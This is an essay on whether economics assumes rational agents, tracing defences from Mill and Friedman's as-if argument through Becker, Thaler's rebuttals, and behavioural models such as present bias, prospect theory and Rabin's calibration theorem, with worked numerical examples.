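Economists were answering the charge that this assumption is absurd long before behavioural economics existed. In *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote that political economy considers man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will get it. He added that no political economist had ever been "so absurd as to suppose" that real people are like this. Defenders still quote this sentence, as Sieroń (2020) does in *Some Problems of Behavioral Economics*, near the start of his argument that behavioural economists attack a straw man.

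Mill used an unrealistic picture of man because several causes act on people at once, and he thought a science had to study causes one at a time. Astronomers needed separate laws for the pull on a planet and for its motion along a tangent before they could explain its orbit. In the same way, Mill's economist works out what people would do if their only motives were a desire for wealth, a dislike of work and a taste for expensive pleasures. The economist then corrects the answer for any other motives that matter in a particular case. The conclusions don't apply where wealth isn't people's main aim.

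This helps the defenders, but Mill's disclaimer is mostly about greed. He asks economists to correct for other motives, and says little about people who want wealth but pursue it badly. His sentence is therefore a weak answer to Thaler's main complaint, that economists' agents are too clever. Mill also reported that his colleagues had a bad habit of concluding "as a matter of course" that a labourer would act in a certain way once they had shown that he could obviously earn more by doing so. He wished textbooks would print their artificial definition of man at the front, as Euclid did with his definition of a line, so that people would be less likely to forget it.

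Thaler finds similar candour in Irving Fisher, who in 1930 offered the first modern theory of how people trade off the present against the future but did not think it described them well. Fisher told the story of a farmer who never mended his leaky roof because he couldn't do it in the rain and there was no leak in dry weather. Thaler guesses that economists lost this good sense after the Second World War because rational models were the easiest to solve. He doesn't blame them for starting with such models, since physics students also begin with objects in a vacuum. But physicists never denied that air exists, whereas economists, in his account, either denied that people depart from the rational model or insisted that the departures made no difference.

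### Lester, Machlup and the billiard player

In 1946 the *American Economic Review* published a dispute about this assumption. According to the textbook theory, a firm hires workers until the last one adds as much to its costs as to its revenue. If a baker must pay each assistant $150 a day, and the first would bring in $300 a day, the second $200, the third $160 and the fourth $120, the baker should hire three. Richard Lester of Princeton asked business owners how they made such decisions, found little that resembled this calculation, and expressed "grave doubts" about the theory.

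Fritz Machlup replied that owners who could not calculate their marginal costs and revenues would still come close to the right choice by intuition. In a passage that Sieroń quotes, Machlup argued that explaining an action must often include steps of reasoning that the person never consciously takes. On this view, if the theory predicts that a baker will hire three assistants, her hiring three supports it whatever reasons she gives, and her hiring five counts against it.

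Milton Friedman, the father of David Friedman, turned this reply into a general rule in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that assumptions are never realistic, and that the only question is whether they are good enough approximations for the purpose, which economists can find out only by checking the theory's predictions. His first example was the formula for a body falling in a vacuum,

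s = ½gt².

A ball dropped from a roof should fall 64 feet in two seconds, according to the formula for falling bodies with g at 32 feet per second per second. It very nearly does, despite the air, but a feather does not. The air pressure is the same for both, so nobody could tell from the pressure alone which objects the formula suits.

Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of the table and could calculate instantly. Nobody thinks he does, but the hypothesis is believable because a player who couldn't achieve much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman claimed that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and maximised their expected returns. He expected this because a firm will grow if its decisions happen to be profitable and run out of money if they aren't, whether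 those decisions come from habit, chance or anything else. Armen Alchian had made a similar argument in 1950, comparing the economist to a biologist who predicts which organisms will survive a change in their environment.

Friedman did not believe that businessmen solve equations. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book of papers about his essay, describes the essay as the most cited, influential and controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Readers still disagree about its meaning. Many think Friedman treats theories only as instruments for prediction, while Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reads him as a realist about causes.

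Friedman also held that a hypothesis includes a statement of where its formula works, so a physicist who uses the vacuum formula has to say whether it applies to feathers. Likewise, an economist who claims that households save as if they had solved for the best lifetime plan needs evidence about how households save. Successful predictions about bakers do not provide that evidence, and neither does the survival argument, because a household that saves too little does not go out of business.

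### Becker's random shoppers

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that one of the theory's most famous predictions, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, doesn't require rational consumers. He considered two kinds of irrationality, which Peck (2004) summarises as inertia and random choice. Inert consumers try to keep buying what they bought before, while the others choose at random from what they can afford.

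Suppose each shopper has $100 to spend on bread and other things, and splits it between them at random, with every split equally likely. When a loaf costs $1, she may buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, so the average is 50. When the price rises to $2, she can buy at most 50 loaves, and the average falls to 25, even though no shopper has compared prices or even wanted bread.

In symbols, if I is her income, p the price of a loaf and α the share of income that chance assigns to bread, she buys

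x = αI/p.

Average demand is therefore the average of α, here ½, times I/p. Peck (2006) points out that the shares don't have to be equally likely. If shoppers spent an average of 30 per cent of their income on bread, demand would fall from 30 loaves to 15.

Some of this fall occurs because more expensive bread makes the shoppers poorer, but average purchases would fall even if they were compensated. If each shopper received an extra $50 when the price doubled, she could still afford 50 loaves and 50 units of other things. She could buy between 0 and 75 loaves, and the average would be 37.5, which is still below 50. A similar argument applies to shoppers who buy the same things out of inertia. Someone who used to buy 80 loaves and 20 units of other things would need $180 to do it again, so with only $100 she must cut back, however little attention she pays to prices.

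Becker thus proved that budgets alone can make average demand slope down. This gives defenders of the standard theory some support, because evidence that individuals choose badly doesn't by itself overturn the law of demand. But it also weakens the argument from successful predictions. If random and rational shoppers both buy less bread when it gets more expensive, a fall in sales is no reason to prefer the rational model, and the two hypotheses do equally well on Friedman's own test.

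Peck notes that the random shoppers' average demand exactly matches that of a rational consumer with Cobb-Douglas preferences, who always spends a fixed share of income on each good. An economist who saw only total sales might conclude that the typical shopper's utility was √(xy), where y stands for the other things, and calculate that she needed about $41 more after the price rise to be as well off as before. That would be correct for a real Cobb-Douglas consumer. For people who choose at random, the figure is meaningless because they have no preferences by which to judge whether the price rise made them worse off. A downward-sloping demand curve therefore does not justify claims about welfare.

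It doesn't predict particular choices either. If the price doubles and every shopper picks again without the extra $50, one in four will buy more bread than before. A shopper who gets the extra $50 can also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. She might buy 20 loaves and 80 units of other goods at the old price, then 60 loaves and 30 units of other goods at the new one, though she could have afforded either combination both times.

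Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not really got rid of rationality, since the consumers in his model take market prices as given. The model does assume that sellers post prices and that shoppers stay within their budgets. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog post, draws a more radical lesson, that the explanation lies in budgets and institutions rather than in individual rationality, though its writer admits that Becker explicitly disclaimed this view. The lesson is fair for the slope of demand curves, though not for everything else economists want to explain.

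Experimenters have since used the random shopper as an alternative to the rational one. Moscati and Tubaro survey six such experiments in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*. Andreoni and Miller used their simulated choosers for the same purpose.

### Economics without minds

Friedman asked economists to ignore what businessmen said about their reasons. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, went further and argued that evidence about what goes on in people's heads has no bearing on economic models. In their account, economics is about choices and its models make no assumptions about the brain, so brain scans cannot refute them. To refute a model, a critic has to change people's circumstances and show that their choices don't respond as the model predicts.

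Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) found the best part of this argument sensible. If two fields study completely different things, results in one can't contradict results in the other, just as a discovery about cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he objected that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

Economists don't rely only on people's choices as evidence. Schipper, in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics makes meaningful use of other evidence and must do so, because it has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal. Romeo's choice alone, for example, doesn't reveal his mistaken belief about Juliet.

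The mindless view protects the standard model from objections based on neuroscience, but not from much of the behavioural economists' evidence, which consists of choices. For example, people choose differently between the same gambles when the wording changes. And if a utility function only summarises what people choose, an economist can't use it to say that they are better off with what they chose without also assuming that people choose what is good for them, which is a claim about how well their minds work.

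### What "rational" means in different fields

Essays on method are an imperfect guide to how economists work. Cowen (2001), in *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?*, examined research practice field by field and found no single assumption about rationality and no single attitude towards it. He distinguished five ways of understanding rationality: as a description that could be false, as merely transitive preferences, as a tautology that fits any behaviour, as an ideal to aim at, and as a useful way to organise research.

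| Field | What rationality amounts to | How economists in the field typically treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer choice without risk | Choices that fit some utility function | As a tautology |
| Choice under risk | Expected utility | As a hypothesis in the laboratory and a convenience elsewhere |
| Macroeconomics | Rational expectations | As testable, and useful even when it fails tests |
| Finance | Informed investors who correct prices | As testable and in dispute |
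| Labour economics | Little more than a liking for income and leisure | As a convenience, with the data deciding |
| Game theory | Several rival concepts of equilibrium | As the thing to argue about |
| Experimental economics | Whatever assumption is under test | As open to refutation, and often refuted |

Labour economists often use expected utility theory to model how much workers decide to slack, given the chance that the boss will catch and fire them. According to Cowen, most economists who use the theory this way consider it "both falsifiable, and false, yet useful nonetheless", because its failings have little to do with why people slack.

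Share prices can match what shares are worth even if almost no investors are rational, provided that the few who are can borrow without limit. If a share is worth $30 and irrational traders push it down to $20, one rational investor can keep buying with borrowed money until the price returns to $30. This argument assumes very little about the average investor, but unlimited borrowing is a strong assumption about banks.

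Game theorists can't agree on what a rational player would do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. When the same pair play ten rounds, the usual equilibrium is for both to defect from the start. Cowen reports that most game theorists don't do this when they play for real money.

Cowen's 2001 account of typical uses is an informed insider's impression, since he did not count how often each occurred. It still suggests that "economists assume people are rational" is several statements, some true and some false. This variety also lets defenders evade criticism. For example, experiments contradict the independence axiom, which expected utility theory needs. A defender could answer that the subjects enjoyed the hope of winning as well as the prize, and count that hope as part of the outcome.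 Cowen explains that few economists do this because every outcome would then depend on its own probability, which would make the theory unusable. He asked critics of economics to be blunter and more specific about their objections, and defenders should be too.

### Thaler's replies

In his 2016 address, Thaler went through the usual defences, which he called "explainawaytions", Matthew Rabin's name for them. He first attacked Friedman's as-if defence. He said it is no accident that Friedman's billiard player is an expert, whereas the theory of saving over a lifetime is about typical citizens, who have had no chance to become experts at it.

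Even experts fail when a problem is hard enough. Thaler's contrast between noughts and crosses and chess rests on a proof. Chess involves no luck, so if both players always made the best moves, every game would have the same result, whether a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In draughts, which has been solved, unlike chess, that result is a draw. Grandmasters' chess games end in all three ways, so at least one player must be making mistakes in many of them.

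This reply succeeds against anyone who assumes optimal choice without asking how hard the problem is. It does not refute Friedman's rule, and Thaler doesn't claim that it does. He ends by recommending Friedman's advice to judge theories by their predictions. The as-if defence leaves open where the formula works, and Thaler has in effect proposed an answer. On his account, optimal choice is a good assumption for easy problems such as buying eggs, as the formula for falling bodies is for a ball, but a poor one for hard problems such as saving for retirement, as the formula is for a feather.

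A second defence is that mistakes cancel out. Herbert Simon suggested in the 1950s that people settle for an option that is good enough, and many economists replied that this made no difference if people erred as often in one direction as in the other. But Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found errors that tend to go in one direction. For instance, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most Americans think homicides account for more gun deaths than suicides do, but gun suicides are nearly twice as common.

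Thaler's answer refutes the idea that errors must cancel. Muth had already allowed that strongly correlated mistakes would harm his theory, so the dispute is over how often they occur and how much they matter in a given market. Even when errors do cancel, the defence applies only to the total, not to each household's decision. If half of all households save $100 a month too much and the other half $100 too little, the model predicts total saving perfectly even though every household has made a mistake.

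Other economists told Thaler that people would choose well if enough money depended on it, or if they had a chance to learn. He heard these arguments mostly in workshops, so his account is first-hand evidence of what his colleagues believed, though he is also their critic. He answers that the two arguments conflict, because people generally get less practice at bigger decisions. They buy milk twice a week and get good at it, but they buy cars rarely, and they choose a career or save for retirement perhaps once.

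To show that even practice may not help, he described an unpublished experiment that he and Kahneman had run years earlier. A coin toss decided between two envelopes, Heads and Tails, each holding chips numbered 1 to 20, and the experimenter then drew a chip from the chosen envelope. Subjects could bet on any five numbers across the two envelopes. A correct number paid $2 from Heads and $3 from Tails. The chance of winning is one in eight however a subject divides the five bets, so putting all five on Tails is best, even for someone who dislikes risk. About half of the subjects, who were MBA students, did so. The others split their bets, most often three on Tails and two on Heads. After nine more rounds, one subject had learned to bet only on Tails, and another had stopped doing so.

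The result is striking, but it is a weak test of learning. The usual split costs only five cents a round on average, and a subject who wins one round in eight has little to learn from. Thaler's evidence on stakes is better. Psychologists had found that people will choose a nearly certain $10 over an 11 in 36 chance of $30, yet demand a higher price to sell the long shot. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet, but asks $8 for it and $11 for the long shot. She prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot at $11, prefers $11 to $8, and values the safe bet at $8, so her preferences are circular. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that such reversals would disappear if people played for real money. Real money made subjects more attentive, but the reversals became more frequent.

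Thaler says he knows of no replicated error of this kind that vanished when the stakes became significant. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who claims that higher stakes eliminate these errors, at least for the sums that experimenters can afford. But his argument that people get few chances to learn from high-stakes decisions is too simple. It fits households well, but a professional trader or an airline's pricing department makes large decisions every day and sees the results. Households can also learn from their parents' mistakes or pay for advice.

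The last defence is that markets remove irrationality even if individuals can't. Thaler gives the counterexample of Homer, who finishes a rich dessert because he has paid for it. Homer gets fatter, but no restaurant can make money by taking his plate away. This shows that competition fails to correct some mistakes, though it may still correct others.

### Four uses of one model

Thaler thinks economists use one theory for two jobs, finding the best choice and predicting the actual one, which he compares to using a hammer both to drive nails and to apply paint. Economists use the rational model in at least four ways, so a finer division helps. For example, a model of lifetime saving might imply that certain workers would do best to save 12 per cent of their pay, when they actually save 5 per cent.

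As a *description*, the model is correct only if these workers make the best choice open to them. The 5 per cent they save refutes it, unless the economist has misjudged their preferences or circumstances. As an *approximate prediction*, the model only has to come close, or get the direction of a change right. It is far off on the level of saving, but it might still predict correctly that a tax change will make people save more. As a *benchmark*, it provides a reference point, and economists then try to explain the gap of seven percentage points. The gap alone can't refute a benchmark, though a benchmark that never helps anyone find an explanation is useless. As a *standard for advice and welfare*, the model implies that the workers ought to save more.

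The last of these contains its own tension, between two incompatible assumptions about the same workers. A financial adviser who recommends 12 per cent assumes that the workers have made a mistake by choosing 5 per cent, while an economist who judges policies by what people choose for themselves assumes that 5 per cent is best for them.

Much of the dispute arises because people switch between using the assumption as a benchmark and using it as a description of behaviour. An economist may defend the model as only a benchmark, then treat it as a description by opposing a pension reform on the grounds that workers already save what suits them. Thaler gives a similar example from finance. He calls the hypothesis that markets price shares correctly "highly useful, indeed essential", because researchers needed a benchmark against which to identify anomalies, but he sees a danger in policymakers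 believing it. He argues that during the housing boom of the 2000s, officials should have tightened mortgage lending in the cities where prices had risen most relative to rents, and that people who think bubbles are impossible see no need for this.

Critics also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow when they argue that economists should do without a benchmark because people fall short of it. Sieroń accuses behavioural economists of inconsistency, since they mock *homo economicus* as a picture of people and then use him to decide which choices are mistakes. This is no more contradictory than marking a child's sums by the rules of arithmetic that the child has broken. Sieroń also reasonably questions whether perfect consistency is the right standard for human beings.

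If Kahneman is right, the confusion began with the theory's supporters. In his Nobel lecture, quoted by Davis (2018) in *Extending Behavioral Economics' Methodological Critique of Rational Choice Theory*, he said that models of choice had long done "double duty" as norms and as idealised descriptions. Davis adds that this double status protects the axioms, because their defenders can call a conflicting fact an "anomaly" and disregard it. Some defenders may have disregarded anomalies, but the wide readership of Thaler's columns suggests that many economists did not.

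People who need accurate predictions tend to be less dogmatic. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) describes two trading strategies developed for hedge funds. John Geanakoplos, an economist, traded mortgage securities using equilibrium models with behavioural modifications. Doyne Farmer, a physicist, looked for patterns in past share prices and did not use equilibrium. Both strategies made money, which supports the rational model as a starting point for prediction, though not as the only one.

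Sieroń claims that economists have always known that real people don't behave like *homo economicus*. But some economists have defended the model as a description of what people do, rather than how they think. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), Becker wrote that the approach was "applicable to all human behavior", whether the people were "brilliant or stupid" and the decision large or small. He assumed that people maximise, but not that they are selfish, well informed or aware of maximising anything. He wanted economists to apply this assumption "relentlessly and unflinchingly". In his account, a heavy smoker may know the risks and find that the extra years of life are not worth quitting for. He concluded that most deaths are "to some extent 'suicides'", since people could have postponed them by putting more resources into staying alive.

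When someone passes up an apparent gain, an economist following Becker looks for a hidden cost, which may be psychological, instead of calling the choice irrational. Becker admitted that this made the approach almost tautological, but he thought its predictions justified it, such as the prediction that more education would make people healthier even while they spent less on medical care. But an economist could explain away the workers who save 5 per cent in the same way, by supposing that saving more has some cost that nobody has noticed. For this reason, Thaler calls transaction costs an "all-purpose fudge factor" and wants economists to measure such costs before using them to explain anything.

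## Behavioural models that contain the rational model as a special case

Economists can explain away an awkward fact by assuming a hidden bias as easily as by assuming a hidden cost. If workers save only 5 per cent of their pay, one economist may blame transaction costs and another irrationality, but neither has predicted what the workers will do when their wages rise. Behavioural economists therefore need some discipline too, and Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, proposed that they get it by building "portable extensions of existing models". The economist adds a parameter, a number that represents some psychological tendency, and one value of that parameter gives exactly the old model. She then estimates the value from data. The extension is portable if it makes predictions wherever the old model did, so she can't invoke the tendency in one setting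 and ignore it in the next.

In lecture slides from 2010, Rabin divided the history of behavioural economics into three waves. Economists first collected anomalies, then modelled some of them precisely, and later began to treat the old and new assumptions as special cases of the same general models. This history does not show economists abandoning *homo economicus*. In *Psychology and Economic Theory*, the syllabus of a graduate course at Harvard, Rabin (2014) told students that the material was "totally not an alternative to mainstream economics". In *Behavioral Economics: Past, Present, Future*, Camerer and Loewenstein (2002) note that most of the papers they introduce change only one or two standard assumptions, some of which, such as indifference to fairness, were never central to the theory.

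### Present bias

David Laibson's model of present bias keeps the discount factor δ of exponential discounting and adds one more number, β:

U = u(c₀) + βδu(c₁) + βδ²u(c₂) + βδ³u(c₃) + …

This β shrinks the weight on everything after today by the same proportion. When β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson took the formula from Phelps and Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to model how much one generation cares about later ones.

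Suppose that δ = 1, β = 0.8 and utility is proportional to money. A woman can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 0.8 × 110 = 88 to her, so she takes the $100. She can also choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Both payments are in the future, so β reduces their values to 80 and 88, and she prefers to wait for the larger one. But if she can choose again after 30 days, she will take the $100. With β = 1, she compares 100 with 110 every time, so she always waits and never reverses her choice.

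An economist could find both numbers by asking her two questions. Suppose she wants no compensation for waiting from day 30 to day 31, but would need $125 tomorrow to give up $100 today. The first answer implies δ = 1, and the second implies 100 = β × 125, so β = 0.8. This assumes she consumes the money on the day she gets it. If she would put today's $100 in the bank, the economist would learn little about present bias from her answers and more from her choices about snacks or chores.

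The extra parameter also leads to predictions about saving. People who know they are present-biased will want to limit their own later choices. Robert Strotz, who analysed the problem in the 1950s, had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Laibson applied the idea to assets that are hard to sell quickly. American households held $28.5 trillion of domestic assets at the end of 1994, more than two thirds of it in illiquid forms such as pensions and houses. In his model, these assets protect people's savings from their own later impulses, a protection that exponential discounters do not need. Financial products that give present-biased people quicker access to their wealth may therefore reduce their saving and leave them worse off. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting and Retirement* (Diamond and Koszegi, 2000) applies Laibson's model to the decision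 to retire, which is the kind of reuse Rabin has in mind.

Laibson models a consumer as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game against one another. Each self correctly foresees what the later ones will do. The consumer lacks an Econ's willpower but reasons as well as one, and her best plan is harder to work out than an exponential discounter's.

### Loss aversion and prospect theory

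Another parameter, usually written λ, measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. In the simplest version, a person values a gain of x dollars at x, and a loss of x dollars at −λx. An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 is then worth

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × λ × 100.

With λ = 2, this is 55 − 100 = −45, and she refuses the bet. With λ = 1, it is 55 − 50 = +5, and she accepts. If this formula is right, an economist can infer from her refusal that her λ is at least 1.1. Camerer and Loewenstein describe the standard model as the special case in which this "loss-aversion coefficient" is one.

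Loss aversion is one part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In the revised version, a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ is worth

V = π₁v(x₁) + π₂v(x₂) + … + πₙv(xₙ).

The function v values each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often what the person has now:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. Because α is below 1, each further dollar matters less. Suppose a person with these values can have either $420 for certain or an even chance of $900. Ignoring the π terms for now, she takes the $420, since 420^0.88 is about 203 and half of 900^0.88 is about 199. If she must instead lose $420 for certain or face an even chance of losing $900, both numbers are multiplied by −λ, which reverses their order, so she gambles. According to Rabin's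 slides, this taste for risk among losses was the famously new implication of prospect theory.

Each π is a decision weight, which takes the place of a probability. To find it, the theory first distorts probabilities with the function

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ was about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 per cent chance of a gain counts as about 5.5 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance as about 91 per cent. In a gamble with one gain and one loss, each outcome's weight is simply w(p). When there are several gains, the best has the weight w(p₁), the next best w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on, and the weights for losses start in the same way from the worst. With all these numbers in place, the bet on $110 and $100 is worth about −32, so she still refuses.

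If α, λ and γ are all 1, the formula describes someone who maximises her average winnings. She is rational, but she is also indifferent to risk, so this version does not include the ordinary risk-averse agent who cares about her total wealth. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin fill the gap by letting people care about both consumption and contrasts:

u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r).

Here m is the ordinary utility of consuming c, and n depends on how c compares with the reference level r. If n adds up gains and losses of ordinary utility with equal weight, it doesn't affect her choices, and the model reduces to the standard model, with the attitude to risk that m implies.

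An economist who could choose the reference point after seeing the data could explain almost anything. In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that what determines the reference point was beyond the scope of their article. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people compare outcomes with what they rationally expected, so their model departs from the standard one only when there is surprise or uncertainty. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper. If she knows the price will be $87.50, she buys them. If the price is equally likely to be $87.50 or far more than she could pay, she plans not to buy. She keeps to that plan even when the price turns out to be $87.50, because she has not become attached to the shoes and paying for them now feels like a loss.

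### Rabin's calibration theorem

In the usual version of expected utility theory, people dislike risk only because an extra dollar is worth less to them when they are richer. Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this cannot plausibly explain much caution over small sums, which is why economists need loss aversion to explain why people refuse small bets.

Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 however rich or poor she was. Write u′(w) for the value to her of an extra dollar when her wealth is w. Since she refuses, the $110 must be worth less to her than the $100. Each dollar she might win is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each dollar she might lose is worth at most u′(w − 100), so

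110 × u′(w + 110) < 100 × u′(w − 100).

These two wealth levels are $210 apart, so a dollar loses at least one eleventh of its value to her each time she becomes $210 richer. After eight such steps, it is worth less than half as much to her, since (10/11)⁸ is about 0.47, even though the $1,680 she has gained hardly matters over a lifetime.

The implications for large bets are even stranger. Her next $210 is worth at most 210 times what a dollar is worth to her today, the $210 after that at most 10/11 as much, and so on. The series

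210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …)

adds up to 2,310, so no prize, however large, can be worth more to her than 2,310 times today's dollar. In the other direction, each $210 she loses hurts at least 1.1 times as much as the $210 before it. A loss of $1,680 therefore costs her at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷),

or about 2,401. It follows that she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars, which is absurd. A loss-averse woman whose λ is 2 also refuses the small bet, but she accepts any even bet that could win her more than twice what she could lose. She would risk $1,680 to win $4,000.

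Economists disagree about what the theorem refutes. According to *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter 2006), Cox and Sadiraj replied that the problem affects expected utility of *wealth* but not expected utility of *income*. If the woman considers only what each bet would add to her income or take from it, her refusals at different levels of wealth all concern the same small part of her utility function, and the steps of $210 no longer form a chain. The axioms of expected utility allow this. But someone who thinks about winnings and losses instead of total wealth is already using a reference point, so accepting this reply means accepting a good part of prospect theory. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal 2006) showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many theories that abandon expected utility. The problem therefore seems to come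 mainly from the assumption that people think about their final wealth.

### Using the rational model as a ruler

Thaler compared biases to optical illusions, which he said "demonstrate the need for rulers". Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) quote the remark disapprovingly in *As-if behavioral economics*, but these models do use the rational agent as a ruler. A β of 0.8 indicates present bias only because β equals 1 under exponential discounting. Economists can therefore test the standard model by checking whether their estimate of β differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, which summarises an October 2025 talk by Thaler and Imas, describes expected utility as a benchmark and a null hypothesis, without which prospect theory couldn't exist.

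A common benchmark also makes it easier to compare explanations. Economists have used loss aversion to explain why taxi drivers work towards a daily target and why investors hold on to shares that have lost money. Both explanations modify the same standard model, so economists can check whether the same degree of loss aversion (λ) fits both drivers and investors.

Using the benchmark as a standard of welfare is more contentious. Economists often judge a present-biased person's choices by what she would want if β were 1. By this standard, the woman who takes $100 on the thirtieth day makes a mistake, and a tax can help people like her. In 2006 O'Donoghue and Rabin suggested taxing potato chips and subsidising carrots. But the formula doesn't determine which of her preferences should count. She wanted to wait on every day except the last, which is a good reason to side with her earlier preference,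 though she might reasonably disagree.

Some departures from the benchmark may not be mistakes. In his slides, Rabin warns economists not to assume that "anomalous" choices are errors, and he treats loss aversion mainly as a preference. If losses make someone twice as unhappy as equal gains make her happy, λ = 1 is still a useful benchmark for measuring this, but it would be bad advice to tell her to choose as if her λ were 1.

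### Berg and Gigerenzer's objection

The economist Nathan Berg and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer think behavioural economists have kept far too much of the rational model. In their view, behavioural economists promised realism and then relied on Friedman's as-if defence to justify models even less realistic than the ones they replaced. A person who followed prospect theory literally would have to transform every outcome and every probability in a gamble, multiply them in pairs, add up the results, repeat this for every other gamble and choose the one with the highest total. Laibson's consumer must likewise search through every possible path of spending.

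Berg and Gigerenzer call this history a "repair program". People once thought that a rational gambler maximised his average payoff. Daniel Bernoulli replaced the payoffs with utilities when that theory failed, and Kahneman and Tversky replaced the probabilities as well when expected utility failed. All three theories assume that people weigh everything and add it up. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that house hunters may ignore anything smaller than 2,000 square feet, whereas under the usual utility functions a low enough price could make up for any lack of space. Taken literally, such functions also imply that enough ice cream could make up for losing nearly all one's time with one's grandmother.

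Their baseball example is a good answer to Friedman's billiard player. A fielder catches a high ball as if he had calculated its path from its speed, its spin and the wind. But expert fielders are bad at pointing to where a ball will land, and they often run back before they run in. They wait until the ball is high and then run so that their angle of gaze stays nearly constant, which brings them to where it lands. Both accounts predict that the fielder will catch the ball, but an economist who trusted the as-if account might try to help him by displaying the wind speed, which he doesn't use.

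Berg and Gigerenzer also object that behavioural economists treat the old axioms as the only standard of good choice. They quote a slide on which Laibson wrote, "There is basically only one way to be rational." They say that hundreds of papers document violations of the axioms, but almost none show that the violators earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. Berg, Johnson and Eckel found that people who violated expected utility or were inconsistent over time earned more money in experiments. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer studied what economists believed about a screening test for prostate cancer and found that those who broke Bayes' rule held more accurate beliefs than perfect Bayesians.

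The result on earnings is weak evidence, because people who dislike risk give up some average earnings for safety. The point from the study of beliefs is sounder, because a consistent Bayesian can still be wrong. But Berg and Gigerenzer overstate the lack of evidence that mistakes are costly. In the takeover problem, for example, the typical buyer loses money by failing to reason as a Bayesian would.

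In a newer study that Thaler and Imas discussed in their talk, Akepanidtaworn and colleagues (2023) compared the shares that institutional investors sold with randomly chosen shares they could have sold instead. The investors did much worse than random selling, although they did better than chance when they bought. This is the kind of evidence Berg and Gigerenzer had asked for, because it measures lost money rather than how far behaviour departs from an axiom.

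### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

Rabin's method has a statistical drawback. A model that contains the standard one can never fit a given set of choices worse, because the economist can always set the new parameter to the value that restores the standard model. Berg and Gigerenzer cite a test on 100 pairs of gambles in which prospect theory matched 99 per cent of the majority's choices when researchers picked the best-fitting parameters. With the values from 1992, it predicted only 75 per cent. The priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time and has no adjustable parameters, predicted 85 per cent. Gigerenzer helped to invent this heuristic, and other researchers have criticised it. But the fall from 99 to 75 per cent doesn't depend on the heuristic, and it shows how misleading a good fit can be.

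Binmore and Shaked made a similar complaint about Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness. The model gives an otherwise selfish agent two extra parameters, one for the dislike of having less than others and one for the dislike of having more. According to Binmore and Shaked, Fehr and Schmidt used very different values for different datasets. If so, the model in practice fails Rabin's requirement of portability, even though its formula applies everywhere.

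Rabin has defended his approach against a related challenge from Harstad and Selten, who compared the prospects of optimisation models and models of bounded rationality. In *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics*, Rabin (2013) promises only "imperfect and incremental" improvements. He argues that optimisation models can include much of what psychologists know about the limits of reason while keeping the breadth and precision of the standard theory. Camerer and Loewenstein agree with Friedman that theories should ultimately be judged by the accuracy of their predictions, but they expect more realistic assumptions to produce better predictions. They add that behavioural models can be more precise than standard ones. For example, rational expectations may allow many paths for inflation or share prices, while the assumption that people adapt their forecasts to past experience allows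 only one.

These defences of simple models are reasonable, but they also strengthen Berg and Gigerenzer's demand for tests on new data, since an economist who doesn't claim to describe how people think can justify a model only by its predictions. Johnson (2019), in *Toward a cognitive science of markets*, shares their worry that behavioural models still describe people as optimising, "just over a more inclusive utility function". He accepts that this approach preserves some of the hard-won insights of traditional economics, but doubts that adding one piece at a time to *homo economicus* will ever produce a realistic model of a person.

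*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives some idea of how much the broader models gain. It compares subjective expected utility with two alternatives, using the choices of 154 experimental subjects. For each model, it calculates how much of her budget a subject would appear to waste if the model were true. One of the alternatives includes expected utility as a special case, so the better of the two cannot do worse than expected utility, and the size of the gain is more informative than its direction. The better alternative reduces apparent waste substantially for many subjects, by more than 2.5 per cent of wealth for over half of them and by more than 5 per cent for over a quarter. The reduction is small for most of the others and zero for 15.

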